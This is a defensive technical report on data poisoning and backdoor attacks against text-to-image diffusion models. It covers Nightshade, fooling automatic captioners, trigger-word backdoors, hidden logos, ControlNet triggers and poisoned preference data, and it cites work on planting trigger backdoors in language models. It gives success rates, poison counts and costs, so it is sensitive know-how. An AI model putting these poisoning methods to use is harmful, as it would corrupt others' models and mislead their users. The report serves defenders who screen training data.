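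It may also be easier to establish whether a particular image was in the training set when a model was fine-tuned on only a small set of images. *CGI-DM* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for models fine-tuned this way to copy a style or object. Single-image tests failed on Kohaku-XL-Epsilon, but that doesn't rule out success on smaller sets, since that model was fine-tuned on 5.2 million images.

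For a small adapter, the retailer can skip the approximations and retrain. If its model draws a logo on lamps, it could train a second adapter without the supplier's 600 photos and generate the lamps again from the same noise. If the logo disappears, it could add the photos back one delivery at a time until the logo returns. It should also train an adapter that leaves out 600 random studio photos instead, to see how much the pictures change because the training set is smaller.

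The retailer can't do this for the downloaded style adapter, because it doesn't have the adapter's training images. Switching the adapter off removes the influence of all those images at once, but doesn't show which ones caused a problem.

### What an adopter can run

The methods differ mainly in what the tester must already have.

| Method | What it needs | Whether an adopter has it |
|---|---|---|
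| Single-image membership test | Weights, the candidate image, and similar images known to be outside the training data | Has the weights of an open model, but rarely the comparison images |
| CDI | Weights or access to noise estimates, many candidate images, and as many unpublished ones from the same source | Perhaps for its own photos, rarely for web images |
| NU-DUI | Weights, preferably at least 500 candidate images, and a different type of generator | Yes, if it has the candidates, but the error on the diffusion model was large |
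| Dataset mark | A mark added before training, its detector, and generated pictures | Only for data that it or a cooperative supplier marked |
| Attribution by unlearning | Weights and the training images with their captions | Yes for its own fine-tuning, rarely for the base model |
| Removal and retraining | The training images, the training settings and enough computing power | Yes for a small adapter, no for most base models |
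| Exact removal by ensemble | A model built from separately trained components | No, unless it trains one itself |

With only API access, a tester usually can't use any method in the table except a dataset mark. CDI can work without the full weights, but only if the developer lets the tester submit noisy images and returns the network's noise estimates. Dubiński and colleagues found that CDI needed about a third more suspect images on average with this limited access.

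Even with full access, the tester needs either candidate images or a strange output to investigate. A hidden backdoor may provide neither.

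## Poisoned data that corrupts a concept

An attacker can try to make a model draw the wrong thing for an ordinary word by supplying mislabeled training images, such as photos of cats captioned "dog". Researchers call the word and what it depicts a concept. Corrupting a concept needs no secret trigger, so any customer who types the word may see the result. The company may notice the fault quickly but not know which images caused it.

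### Why a few hundred images can be enough

Even in a dataset of a billion images, only a small part teaches the model any particular word, which makes it easier for one attacker to corrupt a word than the dataset's size suggests. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of 600 million high-quality web images. Over 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the images (240,000), a pattern they call concept sparsity. To change what the model learns for one of those words, an attacker has to compete with at most 240,000 correct examples, not 600 million.

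The researchers first tested plain mismatched image-caption pairs on four models. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned images and updated three pretrained models with 100,000 each. Between 500 and 1,000 mismatched pairs could corrupt a concept. The pretrained models were harder to corrupt because they had already trained on an average of 986,000 clean images per concept, yet about a thousandth as many mismatched pairs in the update could undo that training. A company that fine-tunes a good base model therefore can't rely on the model's earlier training to protect a concept.

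Mismatched image-caption pairs are easy to spot, and they don't corrupt the concept if the developer replaces the original captions with model-written ones, as many now do.

### How Nightshade works

Nightshade avoids both problems by keeping the caption true. The poisoned image is a real photo of a dog with small pixel changes that make the image encoder produce a latent resembling a cat's. A viewer still sees a dog, and a captioning model still labels it as one. But the denoising network trains on the latent, so it receives a cat-like example labeled "dog".

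About 100 Nightshade images could corrupt a concept, compared with 500 to 1,000 ordinary mismatched pairs. Fewer are needed because Nightshade images all push the model's weights in the same direction, while random cat photos differ in pose, lighting and background and so push the weights in partly different directions. Shan and colleagues found that the attacker needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images of the concept, so 100 would be enough against roughly 5,000.

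The damage spread to related words. A model poisoned on "dog" also drew "puppy" wrongly, probably because the text encoder gives the two words similar vectors. Poisoning many concepts at once degraded the whole model, and with 250 poisoned concepts it could no longer draw ordinary prompts properly. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, by a different group (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), reports similar spread in models poisoned to produce unsafe images for harmless prompts. The group considers this a drawback for the attacker because the extra faults make the attack easier to notice. A company that finds one corrupted word should also test related words.

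Nightshade's developers intended it to protect artists. An artist can apply it to pictures before posting them, and anyone who trains on those pictures without permission risks damaging their model. This makes unlicensed training more expensive, though it doesn't prevent copying. A company can therefore end up with poisoned images even if nobody is targeting it. For example, the retailer's supplier might have bought photos from a photographer who applies Nightshade to everything in an online portfolio.

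### Whether it still works on current models

The newest model in the 2023 Nightshade experiments was SDXL, and poisons made with one model also worked on others. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), four of whom also worked on Nightshade, are more cautious in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. They note that the attacker needs to know how the target model encodes images, and they expect poisons made for one model to have little effect on others. A new autoencoder will turn the same pixels into a different latent, so an old Nightshade image may then act as an ordinary photo of a dog.

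Wu and colleagues tested FLUX, a newer transformer-based model, but with kinds of poison other than Nightshade. So there is only weak evidence that Nightshade images posted in 2023 would harm a model such as FLUX.2 or Qwen-Image-2.1. The underlying vulnerability remains, however. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX on plain mismatched image-caption pairs, it drew the wrong thing for the poisoned words every time.

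### Misleading the automatic captioner

Automatic captioning discards an attacker's false captions, but it also gives the attacker a new target, the captioner. Wu and colleagues looked up how 13 text-to-image models got their captions. Every documented model since DALL-E 3 in 2023 used captions written by a vision-language model. All the developers except OpenAI and Google used a captioner that anyone could download, so attackers can study it for as long as they like.

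In this attack, the altered picture might show a statue that the developer's captioning software describes as a cat. The changes move the picture's features, as the captioner computes them, towards those of a real cat photo, without changing any pixel by more than about 6% of the brightness range. The text-to-image model then learns from the statue and its "cat" caption as it would from any other mismatched pair. The attacker doesn't need to know which model will train on the pair, because the mistake is in the caption.

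Wu and colleagues tested altered images on three open captioners. On average, 91% of the altered images from a set of detailed photographs fooled the captioners, as did 72% of those from LAION-Aesthetics, where plain backgrounds leave less room to hide the changes. Prompting the captioners for longer or more careful descriptions made almost no difference.

They then fine-tuned models on 12,500 pairs, with 125 successfully mislabeled images for each of 25 concepts. They generated ten pictures per concept and used a CLIP classifier to measure the share that didn't show the concept. That share was 95% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% for SDXL and 99% for FLUX, compared with about 9% for a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1. Using fewer mislabeled images also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

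| Mislabeled images per concept | Pictures that didn't show the concept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

These figures favour the attacker in two ways. The 25 sets of 125 images made up a quarter of the training data, far more than an outsider could usually contribute to a web dataset. All the images had also already fooled the captioner. At a success rate of 72%, an attacker would need to plant about 174 altered images to get 125 wrong captions. A model trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs is a more realistic case for a base model. In that test, 500 poisoned pairs per concept, or 0.1% of the data for each, gave a rate of 97%.

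Commercial captioners were harder to fool, but images made without access to the target captioner still misled Microsoft's service 42% of the time and Google's 45%. An attacker can pay for captions, keep only the images that work and plant those. Models fine-tuned on such images failed to draw the concept in 82% and 73% of cases, respectively, though this test covered only the four most vulnerable pairs of concepts. Microsoft assessed the work as having no security impact.

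Simple defences at the captioning stage worked until the attacker prepared for them. Compressing each picture as a JPEG before captioning eliminated the wrong captions, but images designed to survive compression still fooled the captioner 89% of the time. Checking CLIP similarity after captioning removed every poisoned pair at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 6% of them once the attacker had optimised against the check.

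A stronger cleaning method, which uses a diffusion model to remove the pixel changes, cut the captioner's mistakes to 1.7%. It also blurred the clean pictures so much that a normal quality filter would have discarded over a quarter of the dataset. Cleaning 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one graphics card. A company with 2,000 images could manage the computing time, but its captions would still be worse.

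The retailer uses its captioner only on its own studio photos, which outsiders have had little chance to alter. Using it on the supplier's 600 photos as well could correct the supplier's mistakes, but would expose the retailer to this attack. It would help to compare the new captions with the supplier's and check any photo where they disagree, such as on whether it shows a lamp or a vase.

### Implosion under many poisons

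A model with one corrupted word is still useful for everything else. In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of corrupting hundreds of words at once. They fine-tuned models on 50,000 pairs, with only 40 poisoned samples per concept, and found that unpoisoned words also stopped working, which they call implosion. Prompts for a seashell or a balloon, for example, produced incoherent pictures.

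They explain it through cross-attention, the part of the denoising network that links words to regions of the picture. In a healthy model, the attention map for "bird" outlines a bird. In an imploded one, the map looks like scattered noise. Their theory is that training has to find one consistent mapping between texts and images, and that contradictory pairs make this mapping harder to learn. They measure the problem with a score for the training data, called alignment difficulty:

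$$AD = 0.8\,F + 0.2\,S$$

Here $F$ is the average distance between each image and its caption, computed with a pretrained image-text model. $S$ measures how much the distances between images differ from the distances between their captions. Poisoning 500 concepts with mismatched pairs raised the score from 0.441 to 0.592, almost entirely by increasing $F$. The models got worse as the score rose. The table shows the share of generated images that both matched the prompt and passed a test of visual quality.

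| Poisoned concepts | Share of training data | Usable pictures, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Usable pictures, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 89% | 88% |
| 100 | 8% | 18% | 50% |
| 250 | 20% | 17% | 46% |
| 500 | 40% | 12% | 38% |

Even at 40 poisons per concept, an attacker who poisons 500 concepts controls 40% of the training data. In these experiments, the total amount of poison rises with the number of poisoned concepts, so we can't tell from the results which does more damage. After poisoning, SDXL drew the wrong things, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 mostly lost picture quality and often produced a single block of colour. Clean-label poisons also caused implosion, but the attacker had to poison more concepts for the same effect.

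Few attackers could supply 8% of a web dataset, though many artists acting separately might contribute a large number of protected images. A fine-tuning set drawn mainly from one compromised source is more at risk. Ding and colleagues found that existing defences couldn't repair an imploded model efficiently, and they recommend going back to a version saved before the attack. A company that trains a separate adapter can easily do this by deleting the adapter file, but one that overwrites its only checkpoint has no earlier version to restore.

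But good pictures don't prove that the data was clean. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes how an attacker might plant backdoors in many concepts while keeping the model stable.

### The poisoned share of one product

Suppose 60 of the retailer's 2,000 images show the same brass lamp, and 20 of those 60 are poisoned so that the model learns a wooden lamp. The overall poison rate is only 1%, but for the lamp it is a third. The share that matters for a concept $c$ is

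$$s_c = \frac{k_c}{k_c + n_c}$$

where $k_c$ is the number of poisoned images of the concept and $n_c$ is the number of clean ones. Here $k_c$ is 20 and $n_c$ is 40. A model that reproduced its training data exactly would draw a wooden lamp about a third of the time, or in 67 of 200 pictures. Real training is less exact, and the poison can have more influence than its share suggests. Wu and colleagues found that their altered images produced a higher loss than ordinary mismatched pairs, which may cause larger changes to the weights.

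If the retailer added 2,000 clean photos of chairs, the overall poison rate would halve to 0.5%, but a third of the lamp photos would still be poisoned. Adding 140 clean photos of the lamp would help more, because it would lower the poisoned share of lamp photos to 10%. Even that might not be enough, since at the 2% ratio measured for Nightshade, 20 optimised poisons could corrupt a concept with 1,000 clean images.

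### Whether count or proportion matters

Larger datasets are safer if an attack needs a fixed proportion of the training data, but not if it needs only a fixed number of examples. In that case, a larger dataset also gives the attacker more places to plant those examples. The results of two large experiments appear to conflict on whether the proportion or the number matters.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, with three runs of each combination. At every size, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, although 250 documents made up 0.0035%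 of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. When they varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had already trained on. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective, so they suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their proportion when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, cautions that the pattern may not hold for still larger models or more complex behaviours.

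In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary contamination instead of a planted trigger. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter text-to-image model on datasets of 100,000 to 8 million images, with 0% to 9.6% of the images unsafe (showing violence or nudity, for example). They then generated 10,000 pictures with each trained model and used safety classifiers to count the unsafe ones. Comparing three of the models helps separate the effect of the number of unsafe training images from the effect of their proportion.

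| Training images | Unsafe images | Unsafe proportion | Unsafe pictures generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

The first two models had the same proportion of unsafe images in their training data and gave nearly the same result, although one trained on eight times as many unsafe images as the other. The first and third trained on the same unsafe images, but the one with the higher proportion produced more unsafe pictures.

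Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the third model went through its unsafe images about eight times as often as the first. To check whether repetition caused the difference, they trained another model on data that was 0.6% unsafe and then doubled its training time. The unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, while doubling the proportion of unsafe data to 1.2% without extra training raised it by 1.6 percentage points. This supports their conclusion, though they ran the longer test only once.

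The effect appeared only with prompts designed to elicit unsafe pictures; with safe prompts, about 1% of pictures were unsafe at every level of contamination. Even when the model was trained on no images flagged as unsafe, 16.6% of its pictures overall were unsafe, which suggests that it can combine harmless elements into harmful scenes. Fine-tuning it on about 3,000 attractive, entirely safe images raised the rate to 25.3%. A rise in unsafe pictures after fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone poisoned the data.

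The two results are compatible if clean examples compete with the poison in one case and not in the other. A secret trigger appears in no clean document, so $n_c$ is zero and $s_c$ is 100%, however much clean text the developer adds. The attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the link between the trigger and the intended output, and that number stays roughly constant. But a prompt for a violent scene overlaps with many safe images of people, streets and weapons. The model learns from both the safe and the poisoned images, so the proportion of poisoned ones determines how often the unsafe version appears.

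An ordinary word such as "lamp" falls between these cases. Clean pictures of lamps counteract the poison, so the attacker needs more poisoned images as the number of clean lamp pictures grows. Pictures of other objects, such as chairs, offer little protection. Nightshade's 2% ratio fits this account.

It remains an inference, because neither experiment tested a backdoor in a text-to-image model. Souly and colleagues trained their larger models for longer on more data, while Friedrich and colleagues kept the training time fixed, and the two teams measured very different behaviours. The closest evidence from images comes from Carlini and colleagues, who used 1,000 poisoned images among 400 million to change how a CLIP-type model labelled a chosen picture. That attack also had a narrow target, with little clean data to counteract it.

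The retailer should therefore count its photos by product and by source. If the supplier provided all 60 photos of the brass lamp, a single compromised delivery could control everything the model learns about the lamp during fine-tuning, even though those photos make up only 3% of the dataset. Counting by product would be less useful against a hidden trigger, because the attacker could spread the poisoned images across the whole catalogue.

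## Poisoned data that plants a chosen output

An attacker may want a fine-tuned model to keep following prompts and drawing good pictures, so that the company releases it and customers see whatever the attacker added, such as a brand's logo or a violent scene. The addition may appear when the prompt contains certain words, when a control image contains a certain mark, or in any picture. This affects which customers see it and how a tester could find it.

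### Early backdoors with text triggers

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes BadT2I, an early attack that planted three kinds of backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.4. One put a small picture in the corner of the image, another replaced an object (a dog became a cat), and the third changed the style, for example to an oil painting. The trigger was a character that takes up no space on the screen, so a user could paste a prompt containing it without noticing.

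With the trigger present, the corner picture appeared in 89% to 99% of generations, depending on which picture the researchers planted. Replacing an object worked 66% or 73% of the time, and changing the style worked 60% to 76% of the time. The backdoor also spread to related words. The model that replaced dogs with cats drew a kitten when the prompt asked for a puppy, although it had never trained on the word "puppy".

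The backdoors barely affected the quality of ordinary pictures. The researchers measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, with lower scores being better. The clean model scored 12.97 and the backdoored models scored between 12.75 and 13.44, so a company relying on this test would probably have approved the backdoored models.

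The attacker in Zhai and colleagues' paper has to control the training run as well as the data, although the title mentions only data poisoning. The training penalizes the model for departing from a clean copy of itself on ordinary prompts, and a supplier who only contributes images can't add that penalty. When Zhai and colleagues left it out, the backdoor was less accurate and the pictures from ordinary prompts were worse. Their best figures therefore overstate what poisoned data can do alone, and better reflect the risk of hiring an untrustworthy firm to train a model.

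Further training on clean images didn't remove the backdoor. After 10,000 steps, the corner of a triggered picture still closely matched the attacker's image. The backdoor disappeared quickly when the clean images' captions included the trigger, but a company would need to know the trigger to do this.

### Common words as triggers

Few customers would type an invisible character by accident. *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of common words as triggers, so that ordinary users activate the backdoor without knowing it. The model still draws everything the prompt asks for, but it changes something the prompt left open, such as a person's clothes or the colour of a wall. In the retailer's tool, for example, prompts that mention both a sofa and evening light might often produce a room with a particular brand of television.

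The poisoned captions are true but leave out the planted detail. Everything a caption mentions is in the picture, which helps the image-caption pair pass a CLIP similarity filter. The researchers discarded any pair that scored below 0.3, the cut-off LAION used for LAION-400M, and about 80% of their generated images passed. They had to generate about 500 images to get 400 poisoned ones, which cost $10 to $15. The study's preprint, *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (2024), lists another $2.80 for writing the prompts.

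The attacker must get these images into the training data and know what type of model the victim will train, but doesn't need access to the training run. The study used more than 200,000 generated images and hundreds of fine-tuned models. The main test covered six planted details, each with 300 varied prompts and 20 pictures per prompt.

| Planted detail | Model | Clean model, both trigger words | Poisoned model, both trigger words | Poisoned model, one trigger word |
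|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald politician in a red tie | SDXL | 12% | 65% | 10% |
| Older person | SDXL | 44% | 69% | 36% |
| Female professor | SDXL | 9% | 69% | 49% |
| Yellow wall | Stable Diffusion 2 | 14% | 50% | 22% |
| Dark-skinned doctor | Stable Diffusion 2 | 18% | 81% | 33% |
| Top hat on a famous scientist | Stable Diffusion 2 | 7% | 47% | 10% |

The preprint describes the increase as four- to eightfold, but for the older person it was about 1.6-fold. The CLIP similarity between prompts and pictures stayed almost the same, so the poisoned models followed prompts about as well as the clean ones. Some backdoors also took effect when the prompt contained only one of the two trigger words. In that case, the female professor appeared in almost half the pictures, compared with 15% for the clean model, which would make that backdoor easier to find.

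A tester would otherwise have to try many word combinations, since just 200 common words give 19,900 pairs, and wouldn't know which detail to look for. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base on the same prompts and starting noise would help by showing which details had changed.

The attack also worked in larger datasets. Naseh and colleagues mixed 400 poisoned images into sets of up to 200,000, so as little as 0.2% of the data was poisoned, and the planted detail still appeared much more often than in a clean model's pictures. Fine-tuning the poisoned models again on up to 50,000 clean images weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

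*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for comparison with its own attack. The planted detail appeared in 63% to 95% of triggered pictures, compared with at most 9% for the clean model.

The poisoned images in these experiments show the planted detail, so a careful reviewer might notice that hundreds of pictures contain the same red tie. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper from the computer vision conference CVPR, describes a way to hide the poisoning. The attacker adds nearly invisible noise to an ordinary image and gives it a matching caption. The trigger combines a synonym with a particular sentence structure, and the output can be a harmful picture that was never visible in the training data.

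The paper calls this the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models. That claim depends on how "clean-label" is defined, since Duan and colleagues also apply the term to the attack by Naseh and colleagues. According to a Paper Notes summary of the CVPR paper, the attack succeeded about 97% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 poisoned images, and three reviewers failed to pick out any of those images from among 150 clean ones. The summary gives two different results for the same test, 99.4% and 97.2%, so its figures are best treated as approximate.

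Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that rewriting prompts, which could break up the trigger, didn't reliably stop their attack, which also uses natural words. They needed only 10 poisoned samples for a success rate above 90%. However, their backdoor replaces the whole picture with a fixed image that the attacker chose, which a customer is much more likely to notice than a red tie.

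### Logos that appear without a trigger

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a trigger in *Silent Branding Attack*. They first fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of the same toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The model then drew the toy in every test picture, including a campfire scene whose prompt didn't ask for it. Because no word in the captions accounted for the toy, the model learned it as a normal part of any picture.

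An attacker can use this effect to advertise. In the researchers' scenario, a company hides its logo in a collection of attractive images, on objects where a logo would look natural, and shares the collection online. A model fine-tuned on the collection then adds the logo to the images it generates. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim will use, because the logo is part of the training images themselves.

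The researchers tested eight invented logos on two datasets, one of high-quality Midjourney pictures and one of tarot cards for learning an artistic style. They trained SDXL adapters on each and generated 100 pictures with new prompts.

| Poison rate | Pictures with the logo, Midjourney set | Pictures with the logo, tarot set |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11% | 14% |
| 50% | 26% | 21% |
| 100% | 45% | 40% |

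The logo appeared in generated images roughly half as often as in the training images. An attacker who doesn't use a trigger therefore needs to poison a large share of the dataset, which is unrealistic when the images are collected from the web but easy for a major supplier. The supplier in the retailer's case provides 600 of the retailer's 2,000 photos, or 30%.

The attack also worked on other models. When every training image was poisoned, the logo appeared in 28% of the Midjourney-style pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 24% of those from FLUX. In the tarot-style pictures, the rates were 45% and 34%.

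A company can look for this kind of poisoning with ordinary prompts. If the logo appears in a share $q$ of pictures, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ pictures is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

At the lowest rate in the table, about 10.5%, 20 pictures would give an 89% chance of seeing the logo at least once, and 42 pictures would give a 99% chance. The reviewer still has to realise that the logo doesn't belong there, which is difficult if the logo is unfamiliar and fits neatly on a backpack.

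The poisoned training images were hard to recognise. Jang and colleagues asked people to judge 25 poisoned images and 25 originals. The reviewers easily spotted logos that the researchers had simply pasted on, but rejected few of the images with blended-in logos. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, rejected the blended images about as often as the originals. It could find the repeated logo when given several images together, though the researchers didn't measure how reliably.

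The poisoned models also performed normally. On the Midjourney set, CLIP similarity between prompts and pictures fell from 0.314 to 0.313, and on the tarot set, style similarity fell from 0.880 to 0.872.

Adding a text trigger made the attack far more efficient. At a poison rate of 5%, the logo appeared in 46% of pictures when it was tied to a phrase that users often add to request better quality, and in 49% when it was tied to an everyday object. At 1%, the figures were 7% and 9%. As with a corrupted concept, the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the examples for that phrase or object.

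Logos can also pass from one model to another. The researchers fine-tuned new models on pictures that poisoned models had made. In the strongest of four trials, the first model put the logo in 51% of its pictures and the second in 43%. In the weakest, the rate fell from 18% to 7%. This is a concern for datasets such as MONET, which includes millions of generated images. Even if a developer removed the original poisoned images, a new model could still learn the logo from pictures that an earlier model made.

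### A mark in the control image

A customer of the retailer's tool might upload a photo of a living room to set the layout of the generated picture. ControlNet turns such a photo into a control image, such as an outline. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) put the trigger in the control image. When it contained the outline of a small logo, the model produced an explicit image the attacker had chosen, regardless of the text prompt.

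The researchers, from the AI security company DeepKeep, trained ControlNets for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2. One training set had 1,000 images from ImageNet and the other had 1,000 celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ, so a poison rate of 1% meant only 10 images. The table shows attack success rates on 100 test images.

| Poison rate | ImageNet, version 1.5 | ImageNet, version 2 | Portraits, version 1.5 | Portraits, version 2 |
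|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 90% | 64% | 98% |
| 5% | 100% | 98% | 96% | 74% |
| 10% | 89% | 100% | 96% | 92% |

Lapid and Dubin conclude that the attack succeeds more than 90% of the time at a poison rate of 1%, but the portrait result for version 1.5 was only 64%. The rates don't rise steadily with the amount of poison, so chance differences between training runs probably explain some of the variation.

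The paper assumes that the attacker alters some of the data and has no part in the training. But in the experiments, the researchers stopped training once the backdoor worked on every validation image, which only someone who knows the trigger could do. The results are therefore more relevant to a company that downloads a malicious ControlNet than to one that trains its own on poisoned data.

The researchers also report that pictures made without the trigger look like those from a clean model, but their quality figures don't establish this because they cover only poisoned models.

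The trigger's effect depended heavily on the ControlNet's strength, which is how strongly it guides the picture. Users can usually set this from 0 to 1. Below 0.4 the trigger had almost no effect, but as the strength rose above 0.5, it soon worked nearly every time in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. A company should test a downloaded ControlNet at the strength its product will use, because a test at a lower setting could miss the backdoor.

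### Poisoned preference data

Many developers finish training a model with human preferences. Annotators see two pictures for the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by minimising

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(p, x_w) - r(p, x_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the score the reward model gives a picture for prompt $p$, $x_w$ is the picture the annotators chose, and $x_l$ is the one they rejected. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The image model then trains to produce pictures with high scores. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the image model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

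Duan and colleagues' BadReward attack poisons these comparisons. The attacker submits a good picture of, say, a traffic accident with a worse one, and honest annotators choose the good one. But faint pixel changes make the encoding network represent the good picture as if it showed blood, which people don't see, as with Nightshade. The reward model learns to give higher scores to accident pictures with blood, and the image model learns to draw them.

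The researchers tested six such goals on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using both a reward model and DPO. The clean dataset had 44,900 comparisons, so the 2% poison rate meant about 900 poisoned comparisons. In 22 of the 24 tests, the planted content appeared in 41% to 97% of triggered pictures. The clean models produced it in 0% to 27%. On ordinary prompts, scores for matching the prompt and for visual appeal changed by less than 1%.

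Both failures were attempts to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draw cats in a flat cartoon style. The rate was 2% with the reward model and 16% with DPO. Duan and colleagues suggest that this model rarely draws that style, so training had few such images to reward. An attacker may therefore be unable to plant something the model can barely draw.

Three annotators reviewed each of 120 poisoned pairs. By majority vote, they preferred the poisoned picture in 92% of the pairs and flagged only one as abnormal. Six statistical detectors each caught less than 7% of the poisoned pairs at a false positive rate of 1%.

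Duan and colleagues also argue that preference poisoning can match or surpass poisoning in ordinary fine-tuning. They count seven wins and a tie in 12 comparisons, but they use the better of the two preference methods each time. Counting the methods separately gives eight wins and a tie in 24. This suggests that preference data is a serious additional risk, but that poisoning it is not generally more effective than poisoning ordinary fine-tuning data.

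Clean preference data can also help defenders weaken a planted output. When the researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 through ordinary fine-tuning and then trained it on clean preferences, the planted output gradually became less common. They showed this for only one planted output, so the method isn't yet a dependable way to clean a model.

The attack requires more access than publishing a dataset does. The attacker must be able to submit pictures for annotation and must know which image encoder the developer uses. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume access to the annotation system. Some developers use AI judges instead of people, a setup the study didn't test.

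Preference training is now common. Duan and colleagues list Qwen-Image and Z-Image Turbo among the models that use it, and find no report of it for SDXL or Stable Diffusion 3.5. Their experiments therefore added preference training to models whose developers hadn't reported using it.

### Reassembling a protected work

Poisoned data could also make a model copy someone's work. SilentBadDiffusion, an attack that Haonan Wang and others introduced in 2024, requires the attacker only to contribute data. It spreads pieces of a copyrighted image across many training examples. Jang and colleagues explain that a model trained on these examples can recreate the work when a user enters the right prompt.

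This would be hard to catch by comparing training images with known works, because no single image has to contain the whole picture. If the retailer's model produced a famous illustration, the illustration's owner might reasonably suspect that the retailer had trained on a copy. The retailer could show its training records, but a court might still have to decide whether the pieces or the generated picture infringed copyright.

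The paper's title begins "The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor". This claim is plausible because a better model should be better at combining separately learned elements. If it holds for current models, upgrading to a newer one could increase the risk.

In 2024, Yiwei Lu and others described a related attack in which poisoned images lead DreamBooth or textual inversion, personalisation methods that learn from a few pictures, to reproduce a protected image instead of the expected subject. A company that personalises a model on five pictures should therefore know where all five came from, even if they look harmless.

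### Whether these attacks threaten commercial products

All these results come from laboratory experiments in which researchers prepared the poisoned data and trained the models themselves. They show that the attacks can work, but not how often anyone has used them against a commercial product.

Counting reported incidents would probably underestimate how common these attacks are, because a successful attack leaves the product working normally and customers may mistake a planted logo for decoration. Even a company that noticed the logo would have to show that someone had put it in the training data on purpose.

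The tested models include Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2, which date from 2022, and SDXL, from 2023. Companies may still use these older models, because a downloaded copy keeps working after newer ones appear. The more recent models in these tests, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, are more clearly relevant to companies because their developers license them to businesses. Since attacks succeeded on these models, some would probably also work on FLUX.2 or Qwen-Image-2.1, but the success rates could be quite different.

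The experiments resemble a company's fine-tuning more than the training of a base model, because the researchers started with pretrained models and usually added far less data than a base model needs. Planting a logo that appears without a trigger requires poisoning a large share of the data, so the retailer is more exposed to this attack through its supplier's photos than through the web data used to train its base model. A backdoor with a text trigger might need only a few hundred images, so even a minor supplier could plant one.

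## Screening images and captions one at a time

The retailer can screen the supplier's photos before training on them. The simplest checks apply to each image and its caption separately, without looking for patterns across the dataset. A company usually starts with the checks that need the least compute, so that fewer images have to go through the more demanding ones.

MONET is a useful example because Aubin and colleagues published how many images each stage removed. They started with 2.9 billion image-text pairs, nearly all from LAION and COYO. From those two sources, they dropped images below 512 by 512 pixels and images with a low aesthetic score, a model's estimate of how attractive a picture is. About 91 million of 2.85 billion images remained. After adding the smaller sources and removing duplicates within each one, they had 121.1 million.

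| Stage | Images removed | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-check against Re-LAION | 1.29 million | 119.8 million |
| Unsafe-content classifiers | 1.19 million | 118.6 million |
| Duplicate addresses and perceptual hashes | 1.94 million | 116.7 million |
| Copy-detection network | 5.22 million | 111.5 million |
| Minimum size for the remaining sources | 1.86 million | 109.6 million |
| Blocked domains | 2.42 million | 107.2 million |
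| Watermark detectors | 3.36 million | 103.8 million |

These stages are meant to improve quality, safety and the choice of sources. None of them targets poisoned images, and the quality filters could help an attacker. Those filters kept only about 3% of the LAION and COYO images, but an attacker can choose large, attractive pictures that pass. If every poisoned image passed, filtering would make the poison rate about 31 times higher.

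### File checks and duplicate removal

The software first checks that each file opens as an image and, if the maintainer published a hash, that the picture hasn't changed since. A blocklist of domains uses only the image's address, so it can block a malicious website only after somebody has identified the site as malicious.

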